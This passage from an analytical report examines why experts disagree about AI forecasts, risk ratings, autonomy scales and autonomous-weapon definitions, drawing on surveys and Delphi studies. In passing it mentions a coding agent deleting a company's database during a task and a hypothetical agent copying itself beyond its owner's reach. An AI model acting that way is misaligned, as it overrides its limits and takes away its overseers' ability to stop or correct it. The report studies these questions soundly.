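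Other disagreements remain even when the scenario is fixed. *AI 2027* predicts that once AI can do all of AI research, its abilities will grow explosively. Kapoor and Narayanan expect obstacles outside the laboratory, such as a lack of real-world data, to prevent this, although they say they are more likely to be wrong if AI improves itself. Both sides think that making AI pursue human values is an unsolved problem and that other safeguards are needed. But *AI 2027* predicts that those safeguards will fail against increasingly superhuman systems, while Kapoor and Narayanan trust them more.

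### Trouble with three-way menus

The results of a conditional forecast also depend on which scenarios people can choose from. A November 2025 forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, argued that LEAP's least ambitious scenario already assumed too much progress. In that scenario, AI could plan and book a family holiday as well as a discerning travel agent would, produce songs that listeners would judge equal to a major label's, and make coffee in some homes. Respondents who thought AI would stall had no lower scenario to pick, and the options may have nudged them towards expecting more progress.

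Connacher Murphy, one of LEAP's researchers, replied that respondents were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He added that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. People who disagree about what AI can do today may therefore appear to disagree about 2030.

On average, experts expected 23% of LEAP's panellists to choose the rapid scenario at the end of 2030, but FRI first announced this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. These are different quantities, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote is different from a 55% chance that the candidate will win. You also can't tell from the answer how confident a forecaster is, since someone 99% sure that 30% of panellists will choose the slow scenario and someone only 51% sure of it should both answer 30%. In early December 2025, FRI corrected the mistake by rewording its report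 to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

This error affects the odds that LEAP's experts seemed to give each scenario, not their forecasts of what would happen in it. Karger and colleagues avoided the error by asking respondents for probabilities and checking that these added up to 100%, but they kept the same three scenarios. An economist who expects AI to stall and one who expects steady improvement may both choose "slow", and any difference in their growth forecasts will then look like a disagreement about economics.

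The rapid scenario has the same problem at the upper end, since one person may imagine AI that only just qualifies and another AI far beyond that threshold. It also combines research, writing and robotics, which may not advance together. Karger and colleagues accept that some of the disagreement they attribute to economics could be about capabilities. They think the effect is small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

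### The assumption about adoption

A more serious gap in these scenarios is how widely AI has been adopted, which Karger and colleagues deliberately left open. An economist and an AI researcher might both follow the instructions and suppose that AI can do nearly every job in 2030, but the economist might assume that few companies have reorganised around it and the researcher that most have.

Forecasters sometimes state this assumption openly. Economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was slow and uneven adoption, and they pointed to the decades that passed before electricity and computers raised productivity. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, also lists shortages of energy and chips and the years it takes to build power plants. An economist who gives the adoption argument has offered evidence for the assumption.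 Someone who expects AI to spread faster than electricity did disagrees with that economist on substance, and a better description of AI's abilities won't resolve the disagreement.

Survey respondents also forecast what share of working hours would involve help from generative AI. Their answers give a rough check on how much of the disagreement comes from different expectations about adoption. These are the median forecasts if AI progress is rapid.

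| Group | Working hours assisted by AI in 2050 | Annual growth, 2045–2049 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 62% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 60% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 33% | 4.0% |

Economists and AI experts expect almost the same use of AI but differ by 1.8 points on growth. Superforecasters expect about half as much use as economists do, and slightly more growth. So on this measure, adoption doesn't explain why the groups disagree. The measure is imperfect because work that AI does entirely by itself may not count as anybody's working hours, and group medians can hide a connection between individual answers. A better test would be to fix the level of adoption in each scenario and ask for the growth forecasts again.

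Respondents can also give the same growth forecast while expecting very different futures. Some economists thought that mass departures from the workforce, social unrest or even existential risk could hold growth down if AI progressed rapidly. One respondent might therefore forecast 3% because they expect companies to be slow to use AI, while another might reach 3% by averaging a boom with a chance of collapse. Some of the respondents with the highest growth forecasts doubted that American GDP would still mean much in such a world, and a few thought the United States might no longer exist.

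## What do Delphi panels show about disagreement over AI risk?

Unlike Levy and colleagues' forecasters, panellists in a Delphi study can revise their answers in another round. A panellist who had a different AI system or harm in mind from everyone else can notice the mismatch and correct it. But they can also move towards the majority without noticing the mismatch, and the final numbers would look the same either way.

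Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. The MIT-led study ran in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, panellists saw charts of the group's ratings, along with the written reasons and summaries of them, and could then revise their ratings. Of the 272 specialists, 214 completed all three rounds.

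Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm in one of eight other areas, such as a worldwide loss of privacy or "authoritarian lock-in".

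They did this under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no safeguards aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Average chance of catastrophe by September 2030 | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
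| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The panel put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual, and for five under pragmatic mitigations. No risk fell below 5% in either scenario. Panellists did not estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen, and it can't be calculated from these figures because the risks overlap too much.

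Readers can easily miss that the 10% figure assumes business as usual. The first headline finding on MIT's project website, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives the figure without that condition, and the sentence below it refers to "current trajectories". The site defines the scenario further down, but a reader who already expects governments to add safeguards would not call business as usual the current trajectory.

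### How far apart the panel stayed

Saeri and colleagues say that the rounds should reduce "artificial disagreement", which comes from misunderstood definitions. They give no figures for the spread of answers in each round, which would show whether answers were closer together in November than in September. Panellists may also have had only one chance to reconsider severity after seeing other people's ratings, since the supplement describes that feedback only for the third round.

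The published intervals allow a rough estimate of how much disagreement remained after feedback. The average for dangerous capabilities has a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%, which implies a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points if about 100 people contributed. Among the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed about extinction, who got no feedback, the standard deviation was between 22 and 26 points. The questions are different, so feedback may still have reduced disagreement, but afterward these specialists' estimates differed widely.

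The panel's averages for the 24 risks are closer together under pragmatic mitigations, where they all lie between 5% and 12%. Panellists could still have disagreed with one another just as much about each risk, and Saeri and colleagues don't report whether agreement increased.

Panelists agreed more about who is exposed to each risk. Where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the ratings reached consensus, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". Consensus required at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% (50% in the supplement) to match it. But a median at the top of the scale already means that about half the panel chose it, so some of this contrast comes from the consensus rule.

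### What panellists thought they were rating

The written comments are better evidence about unstated context. Saeri and colleagues published a handful for each risk, chosen partly because they reflected views that several people held. The comments show that panellists read the questions differently, but not how many read them each way.

The financial threshold caused a good deal of confusion. One panellist wrote that AI scams already exceed the catastrophic level of "$20b per year", and another made the same point about cyberattacks. The scale had no annual threshold, so they had presumably spread the $100 billion threshold over five years. Someone who reads it this way and thinks losses are already high enough should put nearly all 100 points on catastrophe, even before considering how AI might change. Someone who pictures a single $100 billion disaster might put two points there. If a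 fifth of the people rating cyberattacks put nearly all their points on catastrophe and everyone else put none, the panel's average would be about 20%, which is close to the actual result.

Another panellist calculated that a million software engineers each losing a year's pay of $100,000 would count as a catastrophe, even in a future where people were flourishing. This raises the question of whether to subtract AI's benefits. A panellist commenting on AI that works less well for some groups raised a more exact version of the question. Some formulas for estimating kidney function overestimate it in certain patients, who then miss out on transplants. The panellist asked whether to count all the resulting deaths, or only the deaths beyond those expected with the most likely alternative, an expensive blood test that many of these patients' insurance might not cover. Two other panellists' remarks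 had prompted this comment, so the feedback did reveal a hidden assumption here. But the panellist wanted a clearer question, whereas the rounds were a chance to revise answers.

Panellists also disagreed about where to count a harm that has several causes. One gave lack of transparency a low chance of serious harm because they counted its bad effects under other risks on the list. Another wrote that opaque systems had already caused deaths, through plane crashes and misdiagnoses. These two could agree about every death and still give very different ratings. A third raised their scores for competitive dynamics after reading the comments, because they decided that a race between developers could lead to other disasters. This panellist seems to have read the question more broadly rather than changed their mind about how dangerous AI is.

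When rating AI that pursues its own goals, one panellist imagined many narrow systems, each causing limited damage, and said they would have given more extreme ratings if they had expected a single superintelligence. Others doubted that AI has goals at all. Someone replied that if a coding agent deletes a company's database while carrying out a task, they would count that as pursuing a goal, even if the agent doesn't form goals as people do. Chalmers's method would work well here, by having both sides drop the word "goal". If they still disagree about whether AI agents will do destructive things that nobody asked for, their dispute is about AI and not just about the word.

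Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the mitigation scenario vague because they worried that a more specific one, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor panellists on numbers they couldn't interpret. They accept that panellists may have imagined different policies, and the comments suggest they did. One panellist's mitigations included slowing AI progress and forcing companies to adopt basic internal security. Another, rating a different risk, thought of content labels, takedowns and screens that offer users a choice. A third objected to the word "cost-effective", arguing that nuclear safety doesn't work by cutting costs. Some of the difference between their ratings must come from these different policies, but nobody can say how much.

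Panellists interpreted the question about AI welfare in two ways. Some rated the chance that AI systems would suffer, while others rated the harm to people from wrongly believing that they do. One of the published comments sets out both questions clearly, but the panel still had not settled on one after three rounds of feedback. The misunderstanding was bad enough that Saeri and colleagues left the AI welfare results out of their main figures.

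Saeri and colleagues describe the disagreement over responsibility as largely about values, and the disagreement over vulnerability as largely about facts. Some of each disagreement is about what the terms mean. One panellist thought that calling regulators responsible for AI risks was like calling judges responsible for crime, because a regulator's job is to make somebody else fix the problem. Another wrote that regulators aren't vulnerable to a failure of governance, since they are the ones who failed. The survey defined both terms, but each definition combined several things. Responsibility, for example, covered who ought to act, who can act and who contributes to the harm.

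### Why 10% and 0.3% may not conflict

The MIT-led panel's figures look incompatible with those from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. LEAP's experts gave about a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, while the MIT-led panel gave at least 10% for each of 18 risks and 21.5% for the highest. The MIT-led panel's figures are about 33 to 72 times as high as LEAP's.

| | MIT-led panel | LEAP |
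| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | More than a million deaths, $100 billion or more in losses, or comparable harm of another kind | Deaths of more than 10% of the world's population, over 800 million people, within five years |
| Cause | Any of 24 risks, including inequality, weak governance and the environmental cost of data centres | AI, directly |
| Human response | No new safeguards aimed at AI | Whatever each forecaster expects |
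| Panel | AI risk specialists, each rating their own areas | Computer scientists, economists, and people in AI companies and policy research |
| Figure reported | Average | Median |

In the survey by Grace and colleagues, a minority of very high answers raised the average risk of extinction or severe disempowerment to about three times the median. If the ratio in the MIT-led study was similar, its medians would be about a third of its averages.

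The assumed human response also matters. LEAP's forecasters could include any safeguards they expected, so the mitigation scenario may be the fairer comparison. For dangerous capabilities, using that scenario lowers the average from 21.5% to 12%. Dividing by three gives a median of about 4%, which is still 13 times LEAP's figure. Both adjustments are guesses, but they show that the choice of statistic and scenario could account for a good part of the gap, even before considering how catastrophe is defined.

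The definition of catastrophe could easily account for the rest. LEAP requires about 800 times as many deaths as the MIT-led panel, which could count a catastrophe in which nobody died. For 2050, LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance to an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, but only 1% to 5%, depending on the pace of AI progress, to the deaths of a tenth of humanity. The looser definition made the same panel's estimate 12 to 62 times as high. The comparison isn't exact, because 50 deaths is far fewer than the MIT-led panel's million and 2050 is much further away than 2030, but both studies use the same $100 billion threshold.

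Counting harms that AI may have contributed to only indirectly probably widens the gap further. When rating the loss of a shared sense of reality, one panellist in the MIT-led study listed the war in Ukraine, trade wars and deaths from disagreements over COVID. Few people would say that AI directly caused these.

Saeri and colleagues also cite their looser definition to explain why forecasting tournaments have produced much lower numbers, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. They say their estimates are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms, pointing to a question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. A tenfold difference would still be a large disagreement, but the platform question is much closer to the one they asked than LEAP's is.

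The two panels may still disagree. Panellists in the MIT-led study gave a single probability covering all ten kinds of harm, so nobody knows how much of it was for mass death. Their adjusted probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was 4%. If one in 13 of those catastrophes would kill a tenth of humanity, their view of this risk would match LEAP's overall forecast. If only one in 100 would, the MIT-led panel, supposedly the more worried of the two, would be the more optimistic on LEAP's question, at least for this risk.

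The panels may also hold different beliefs. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts, particularly about the areas they work in. Researchers would have to give each panel the other's question to separate the effect of these beliefs from the effect of the definitions.

### A panel designed to map disagreement

A Policy Delphi is a variant of the Delphi method for questions with no single right answer. It aims to bring out the full range of opinions and the assumptions behind them, without pushing the panel towards agreement. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, ran one on European AI policy in mid-2024. Twenty-two people responded in the first round and 19 in the second, and 12 of them took part in both. Most were academics, policymakers or think-tank staff, and very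 few came from industry.

Respondents rated many statements separately for likelihood and desirability. The two are easy to confuse in ordinary discussion, because someone who predicts weak oversight of AI may sound as if they favour it. While 86% thought robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade was desirable, only 28% thought it likely. Citizen participation in AI policy showed a similar gap. Ojanen and colleagues think talk of an AI race is partly responsible, since people may rule out policies they like if they assume those policies mean losing the race.

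Other tensions were over which policies are desirable. Nearly half the respondents thought governments were unlikely to severely restrict larger and more capable models on safety grounds; 48% said such restrictions would be desirable and 24% said they would not. Respondents were also divided over whether international cooperation should focus on the most advanced systems. They thought giving authorities the resources to enforce regulation mattered more for keeping it up to date than a technology-neutral definition of AI, which EU lawmakers have emphasised.

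When asked how large the risks of AI development would be over the next two decades, respondents gave an average rating of 3.95 out of 5, with a standard deviation of only 0.65. But in their comments, some worried about near- and medium-term harms to society, such as concentrated power, while others had long-term existential risks in mind. The ratings alone therefore make the panel seem more united than it was. This is the merely verbal agreement that Chalmers warned about.

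Ojanen and colleagues judge that the method was good at revealing different perspectives, and that the comments uncovered nuances that were not visible in the ratings. They also found more consensus, or at least neutrality, than they had expected. Their measure of consensus is generous, however, because it combines the two most popular neighbouring answers. On the likelihood of restricting large models, 41% chose "unlikely" and 41% chose the neutral option, which counts as high consensus.

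The design avoids pressure to conform. In the second round, respondents saw only general findings from the first, and nobody asked them to reconsider their earlier answers. The study shows that people who gave similar ratings were thinking of different risks, but this design leaves unknown how they would have answered if they had all rated the same one.

### A detailed scenario and an ignored baseline

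If vague questions were the main cause of disagreement, experts should mostly agree when given a very detailed one. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts about a single type of attack. A gang of about ten people with $1 million breaks into a business with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public web application, then steals and encrypts its data for ransom.

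The experts received baseline figures for a world where AI gives attackers no real help. These covered how many such gangs there are, how often they attack, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage results. The experts then estimated how each figure would change if the gangs had an AI that could solve certain test problems, starting with easy ones and ending with very hard ones. They gave a range and a written reason for each estimate. After the first round, they discussed their answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then estimated everything again.

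Even so, one expert's estimate was only a third of the baseline. Murray and colleagues say that the expert seems to have ignored the baseline, and that experts may not be using all the information they receive. The expert might instead have thought the baseline was wrong. Either way, at least one of the nine experts did not start from the baseline the researchers had written down. For one factor, another expert gave the same estimate at every level of AI ability. That could be carelessness, or a belief that something other than AI ability limits the attackers.

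The experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage they cause, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. The quantity estimates also grew further apart as the AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100% while a quantity has no upper limit. But the scenario specified which test problems the AI could solve, and the experts had to work out what such an AI could do for a criminal gang, which required more assumptions as the problems got harder.

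Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they might if they took the disagreement as a sign that they could be wrong. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08, or almost no correlation, for one expert to 0.8 for another.

### Rejecting the premise

*Appendix D*, from the American Foundation for the Blind's panel on AI and disability, lists 45 statements on which the experts did not reach consensus. It treats differing assumptions as a normal part of the results. The possible reasons it gives for the disagreement include that panellists interpreted a statement differently, expected different futures, or were unwilling to accept something the statement assumed.

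Statements that fit the last description are easy to find. One is that students with disabilities face unfair accusations of cheating because generative AI is built into their assistive technology. A panellist might agree that the accusations are unfair but blame something else, or doubt that they are common. Another is that AI developers "are accountable" when AI makes biased decisions, which could be a claim about current law or about what would be right.

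The panel considered two separate statements about self-driving vehicles. The first was that many vehicles that can drive themselves, at least in certain settings, will be on the road within ten years. The second was that having more of them would provide accessible transport without a driving licence or a scheduled ride. This is similar to asking for P(s) and P(H | s) separately, and it lets someone doubt that the vehicles are coming without also rejecting their benefits. The panel reached no consensus on either statement, so separating them didn't remove the disagreement. The foundation doesn't say which of its reasons applies to which statement, and nobody has tested whether those reasons explain the disagreement.

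### Convergence or conformity?

When answers in a Delphi study converge, panellists may have cleared up misreadings, or they may simply have been uncomfortable about standing out. The early convergence in Dalkey's experiments fits both explanations, because people would clear up misreadings in the second round, which is also when they would first learn that they were in a minority.

A chart of everyone's answers can influence panellists by showing where the majority is, even when it doesn't show who belongs to it. The usual reply is that panellists are anonymous, but according to *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025), anonymity is meant to stop dominant individuals from swaying the group. Whoever summarises the comments also has some influence over what panellists take from them. In the MIT-led study, an AI-generated summary appeared above the comments on AI with its own goals, and one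 panellist replied to a sentence in that summary. Panellists could read the original comments underneath, which limits the summary's influence.

A better reply is that none of these researchers required agreement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper to the cybersecurity study, states that experts need not reach a consensus or even change their first estimates. Some panellists in the MIT-led study kept their ratings. One had rated every group as highly vulnerable to false information and stood by that rating, while recognising that it might not be the consensus view. Others changed their ratings and explained why. One had thought education was barely exposed to risks from interacting AI agents, but moved it to "highly vulnerable" after considering how many such tools students and teachers now use.

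These explanations count against pure conformity, but people don't always know why they changed their minds, and those who followed the majority had little reason to say so. Any change in the spread would also be hard to interpret for two other reasons. The later surveys came with each person's earlier answers already filled in, so keeping them took no effort. And if the 58 people who didn't complete all three rounds held unusual views, the panel would appear to converge even if nobody changed an answer.

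Following the majority can be reasonable, since a hundred specialists disagreeing with you is some evidence that you're wrong. But someone who defers for this reason hasn't learned what the others were assuming. Researchers could separate the effect of deference from the effect of learning others' reasons by showing some panellists only the group's numbers and others only its reasons. If both groups converged equally, the reasons would be adding little. Neither Saeri and colleagues nor Murray and colleagues made this comparison. In the MIT-led study, though, conformity can't have been very strong on the question of catastrophe, because the specialists' final answers still had a standard deviation of about 24 points.

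## Do disputes about AI autonomy come down to different tasks and settings?

The danger from AI depends partly on what people let it do without them, which they also disagree about. Their arguments use "autonomy" in at least four senses. An agent can act without approval, like a program that sorts email overnight. It can choose its own goals, though people in Field's survey who saw AI as a tool mostly doubted it ever would. It can operate where nobody can step in, because it is out of contact, is too fast to follow, or has no off-switch. Autonomy can also mean users' ability to decide things for themselves and keep the skills to do so.

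An agent can have one kind of autonomy without the others. An underwater drone out of radio contact may still be following a route its owner fixed in advance. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision, and another that has many tools but keeps asking its user what to do. By the paper's definition, the first is more autonomous, though the second can do far more.

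Giving an agent more autonomy can increase or reduce its user's autonomy. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) mentions an agent that helps a blind person on busy staircases, which would give the user more freedom. An agent that translates everything for a language student would leave the student with less skill.

Suppose Ruth and Joel now argue about the sentence "AI agents should not be fully autonomous". Ruth takes "fully autonomous" to mean that nobody can stop the agent, while Joel takes it to mean that the agent finishes its work without asking anyone.

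| Case | Fully autonomous in Ruth's sense? | Fully autonomous in Joel's sense? | Would they allow it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent sorts photos overnight, keeps backups and stops when told to | No | Yes | Both would |
| An agent drafts a contract and waits for a lawyer to approve each clause | No | No | Both would |
| An agent pays bills of any size without asking, but its owner can switch it off | No | Yes | Neither would |
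| An agent copies itself to computers that its owner can't reach | Yes | Yes | Neither would |

Ruth accepts the sentence because she would forbid every agent that nobody can stop, while Joel rejects it because he sees nothing wrong with the photo sorter. They agree about all four cases, so by Chalmers's test their dispute is verbal. Joel might accept the sentence if he took it as a rule of thumb with exceptions. Real opponents may not agree about every case, and we can find out by asking them about one task at a time.

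### Six tasks in intensive care

For *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024) observed intensive-care staff for 30 morning shifts and divided the staff's work into six tasks. They then ran a three-round Delphi survey of 19 data scientists who worked in universities or for makers of health technology. The data scientists chose the best level of automation for each task, given what was technically feasible, and said whether AI should be used for it at all, taking ethics into account.

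| Task | Most popular level | Chose it in round 1 | Chose it in round 3 | Should AI be used? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring patient data | 4: AI works without human input | 63.6% | 72.7% | 92% yes |
| Documenting clinical information | 3: AI could work alone, but people make it more reliable | 90.1% | 90.1% | 100% yes |
| Analysing medical data | 3 | 81.8% | 100% | 92% yes |
| Prescribing medication or treatment | 2: AI helps, but people are always needed | 81.8% | 90.1% | 92% yes |
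| Diagnosis | 2 | 81.8% | 90.1% | 53% yes |
| Interacting with patients | 1: AI can't help significantly | 90.1% | 90.1% | 100% no |

The panel used all four levels, so the task made a very large difference. If someone had asked these experts whether AI should be autonomous in intensive care, one might have thought of heart-rate monitors and another of bedside conversations. They could then have given opposite answers even though they agreed about both tasks.

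Most of this agreement was there in the first round. The later rounds changed few answers, perhaps fewer than the percentages suggest. Although 19 people took part and none dropped out, the percentages for levels are consistent with 11 answers, where one expert counts as 9.1% and two as 18.2%. If there were only 11 answers, monitoring passed the study's 70% threshold for consensus because one person changed their answer.

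Diagnosis is the exception. Nearly all the panelists agreed that AI could help and that a person would always be needed, but the panel split 53% to 47% on whether to use AI for diagnosis. Some opponents worried about bias and opacity. Others thought diagnosis was the core of being a doctor, and that letting AI take it over would threaten doctors' sense of who they are.

Part of this split may still be a difference in wording. One expert who argued against using AI in diagnosis added that it could serve as a "recommendation engine" as long as doctors never relied on it fully, which is close to what the supporters wanted. On prescribing, the same expert had said that human oversight isn't always necessary, and had given automated diagnosis as an example of where AI could do well. Perhaps the expert answered one question in terms of what AI could do and the other in terms of what it should do.

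Bienefeld and colleagues also interviewed 61 intensive-care clinicians, 25 of them physicians and 36 nurses. All of them wanted AI to help with diagnosis, provided they kept the final decision, and none worried about losing status. So the data scientists who objected on doctors' behalf seem to have been wrong about these doctors. The clinicians worried instead that AI would treat every patient the same way. But they didn't choose levels as the data scientists did, so the study can't show how closely they agreed with one another.

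In the interviews, clinicians welcomed automatic monitoring only if it was reliable enough that they didn't have to watch it, a condition that the name of the task leaves out. One nurse said that with existing systems staff still had to do the monitoring themselves, which doubled the effort. People who disagree about automated monitoring may therefore be assuming different levels of reliability, with opponents thinking of today's equipment and supporters of equipment that staff wouldn't have to watch.

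### Broad statements and a particular tool

In the Finnish study *Algorithmic management in the context of organizational leadership and expert work*, Tuomi and Vuori asked 34 panellists much broader questions about Finnish companies in 2035. One statement was that companies would make at least half their strategic decisions without direct human involvement. On a scale from −3 to +3, the median rating was 0.5 for probability and −0.5 for desirability, with standard deviations of about 1.6 for both.

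In workshops a few weeks later, some panellists complained that the statements were too general. One reason was that most Finnish companies are tiny, and a one-person business may adopt AI much more slowly than a large firm. The workshops then produced a list of 16 strategic tasks that AI could do alone, including monitoring competitors and preparing papers for board meetings. The list also includes budgeting and scenario planning, although panellists disagreed about whether AI should do these alone or only assist. Tuomi and Vuori didn't report votes on each task, so we can't tell how much panellists disagreed about the list.

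*Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 14 experts in fields such as medicine, law, bioethics and patient advocacy. They all read about a single tool, software that examines photographs of the retina and gives young people with diabetes an immediate result on whether they may have an eye disease, with no eye specialist checking it. The researchers turned the panel's written answers into statements, and ten of the panellists rated them.

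Nine statements reached at least 80% agreement. For example, panellists agreed that trials should compare the tool with the care an ophthalmologist would give, and that a key problem is knowing whether AI will work at other sites and for other patient groups. Two more had 60% to 80% agreement, including one that a new ethical framework is needed.

Four statements split the panel about evenly, and three of them were about whether evaluating clinical AI differs from evaluating other treatments. According to one of the three, it differs because AI's results may not carry over to other sites or populations. The panel had just agreed that this is a key problem for AI, but they were divided on whether it sets AI apart, since new drugs can also work less well outside the original trial. At the final meeting, panellists agreed that there are differences, but not on how large they are or whether they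 justify changing the rules for research. The disagreement about size looks partly verbal, because two people could want the same trial and still disagree about whether to call AI "different", but whether to change the rules is a substantive question.

These three statements also referred to clinical AI in general, so panellists may no longer have been thinking of the eye-screening tool. The tool had proved more accurate than clinicians, but its description left this out. One survey question suggested that the tool might not match an ophthalmologist, and several panellists worried that poorer patients would get second-rate care. After a panellist pointed out the tool's accuracy, the panel treated second-rate care mainly as a worry about other AI tools.

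Nobody voted on whether the tool should work without a specialist. The study therefore shows what experts argue about when they assume a tool will work autonomously, but not whether a detailed description would persuade opponents of that autonomy to accept it.

### Does a scale settle it?

Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face say some of the confusion about AI agents comes from people treating them all alike. They propose a five-level scale of autonomy, and Feng and colleagues propose another.

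| Level | Mitchell and colleagues: what the AI model controls | Feng and colleagues: what the user does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | Nothing about what the program does next | Directs the work and asks for help when needed |
| Second | Which path the program takes | Plans and works alongside the agent |
| Third | Which tool to use, and how | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
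| Fourth | Which steps to take, and when to stop | Approves important actions and helps when the agent is stuck |
| Highest | New code, which it writes and runs | Watches, with only an emergency off-switch |

The two scales measure different things, so they can rank the same two agents in opposite orders. An agent that writes and runs new code but asks permission for anything important is at the highest level of Mitchell and colleagues' scale but the fourth level of Feng and colleagues' scale. An agent that repeats a fixed set of calculations, and that people can only switch off, is at the highest level of Feng and colleagues' scale but below the highest level of Mitchell and colleagues' scale.

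Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, the highest level on their scale. They considered 14 values, including safety, privacy and accuracy, and found that risks to people increase as people give up control. They saw no clear benefit of full autonomy that would outweigh these risks. As a warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and only human cross-checking revealed the mistake.

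How much Mitchell and colleagues would forbid depends on which of their definitions one uses. In their text, a fully autonomous agent can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels leaves out the constraints. A coding assistant that writes a script and runs it in a sealed test environment is therefore fully autonomous according to the table, but probably not according to the text. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale on which full autonomy means performing all tasks without oversight or control, and reports that no such agents are yet in operation. Depending on the definition, the agents that Mitchell and colleagues oppose either don't exist yet or are already used by many programmers.

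Feng and colleagues describe cases in which their highest level of autonomy may be justified, but this may not conflict with Mitchell and colleagues' view. One case is an agent in a closed environment, where its mistakes can't affect the outside world. Mitchell and colleagues' definition may not cover that agent, because a closed environment is a predefined constraint. Feng and colleagues also accept that the risks of the highest level may outweigh the benefits in most cases.

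A real disagreement could remain over their other case, in which the information is so complex that a person who intervenes makes the result worse. Mitchell and colleagues hold that people should always keep some control. The two papers are compatible if an off-switch is enough control, but they conflict if people must be able to correct the agent as it works. In that case, someone has to decide whether human control is worth a worse result.

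A scale of autonomy levels changes the question from whether AI should be autonomous to which level should be the maximum for each task. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would set this maximum for a particular agent in a particular environment. Their scale describes how agents behave but doesn't determine which levels are acceptable, so whoever issues the certificates would still have to settle the dispute over how much autonomy to allow.

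They would also have to decide how to test an agent. Feng and colleagues suggest running it with no help, then adding human involvement until it reaches a chosen success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds 85% of the time alone and 96% of the time with a person approving its actions. It would be at the highest autonomy level if the required rate were 80%, but at the fourth level if the required rate were 95%.

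Agents at different levels of autonomy may pose similar risks. Feng and colleagues judge this to be true of an agent that can earn money by itself and one that needs a user's simple approval to do so. If users click "approve" without reading, requiring their approval does very little to reduce the risk.

Details can also disappear when other people adopt a scale. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own AI agents by risk, uses Feng and colleagues' levels. But at its highest level, the user can only monitor the agent, with no mention of an off-switch. Two companies could both allow "level 5" agents and have very different rules about stopping them.

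### Weapons that choose their targets

How a treaty defines autonomous weapons can determine what it forbids. A United Nations group of government experts has been working on a definition under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its December 2025 *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can meet this definition even if a person sets the target's parameters in advance.

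Earlier drafts of the definition were broader. The July 2024 version, which Article 36 (2024) reproduced with comments, required only that a weapon could select and engage a target. A later draft, quoted in a briefing by Article 36 (2025), used the wording "identify and/or select, and engage". If a soldier identifies five vehicles as possible targets and the weapon chooses one and fires, both earlier versions cover the weapon, but the December 2025 version may not. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) expressed concern that states could use the word "identify" to narrow the definition.

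China has proposed a far more demanding test for a ban. In the People's Republic of China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), the weapons to prohibit have all five of these features:

- They are lethal.
- No human intervenes at any point in the task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of conditions and targets.
- They learn and expand their abilities beyond human expectations.

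The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), calls the group's draft definition "workable and principled" but proposes adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and tanks. Here is how the three texts would apply to four imaginary weapons.

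| Weapon | Meets the group's December 2025 definition? | Banned under the Red Cross proposal? | Banned under China's proposal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A ship's gun that shoots down missiles by itself, which the crew can switch off | Yes | No | No |
| A drone that finds and kills people it classifies as fighters, which its operator can recall | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same drone, with no way to recall it | Yes | Yes | No |
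| A machine that kills everyone it meets, can't be stopped and teaches itself new abilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |

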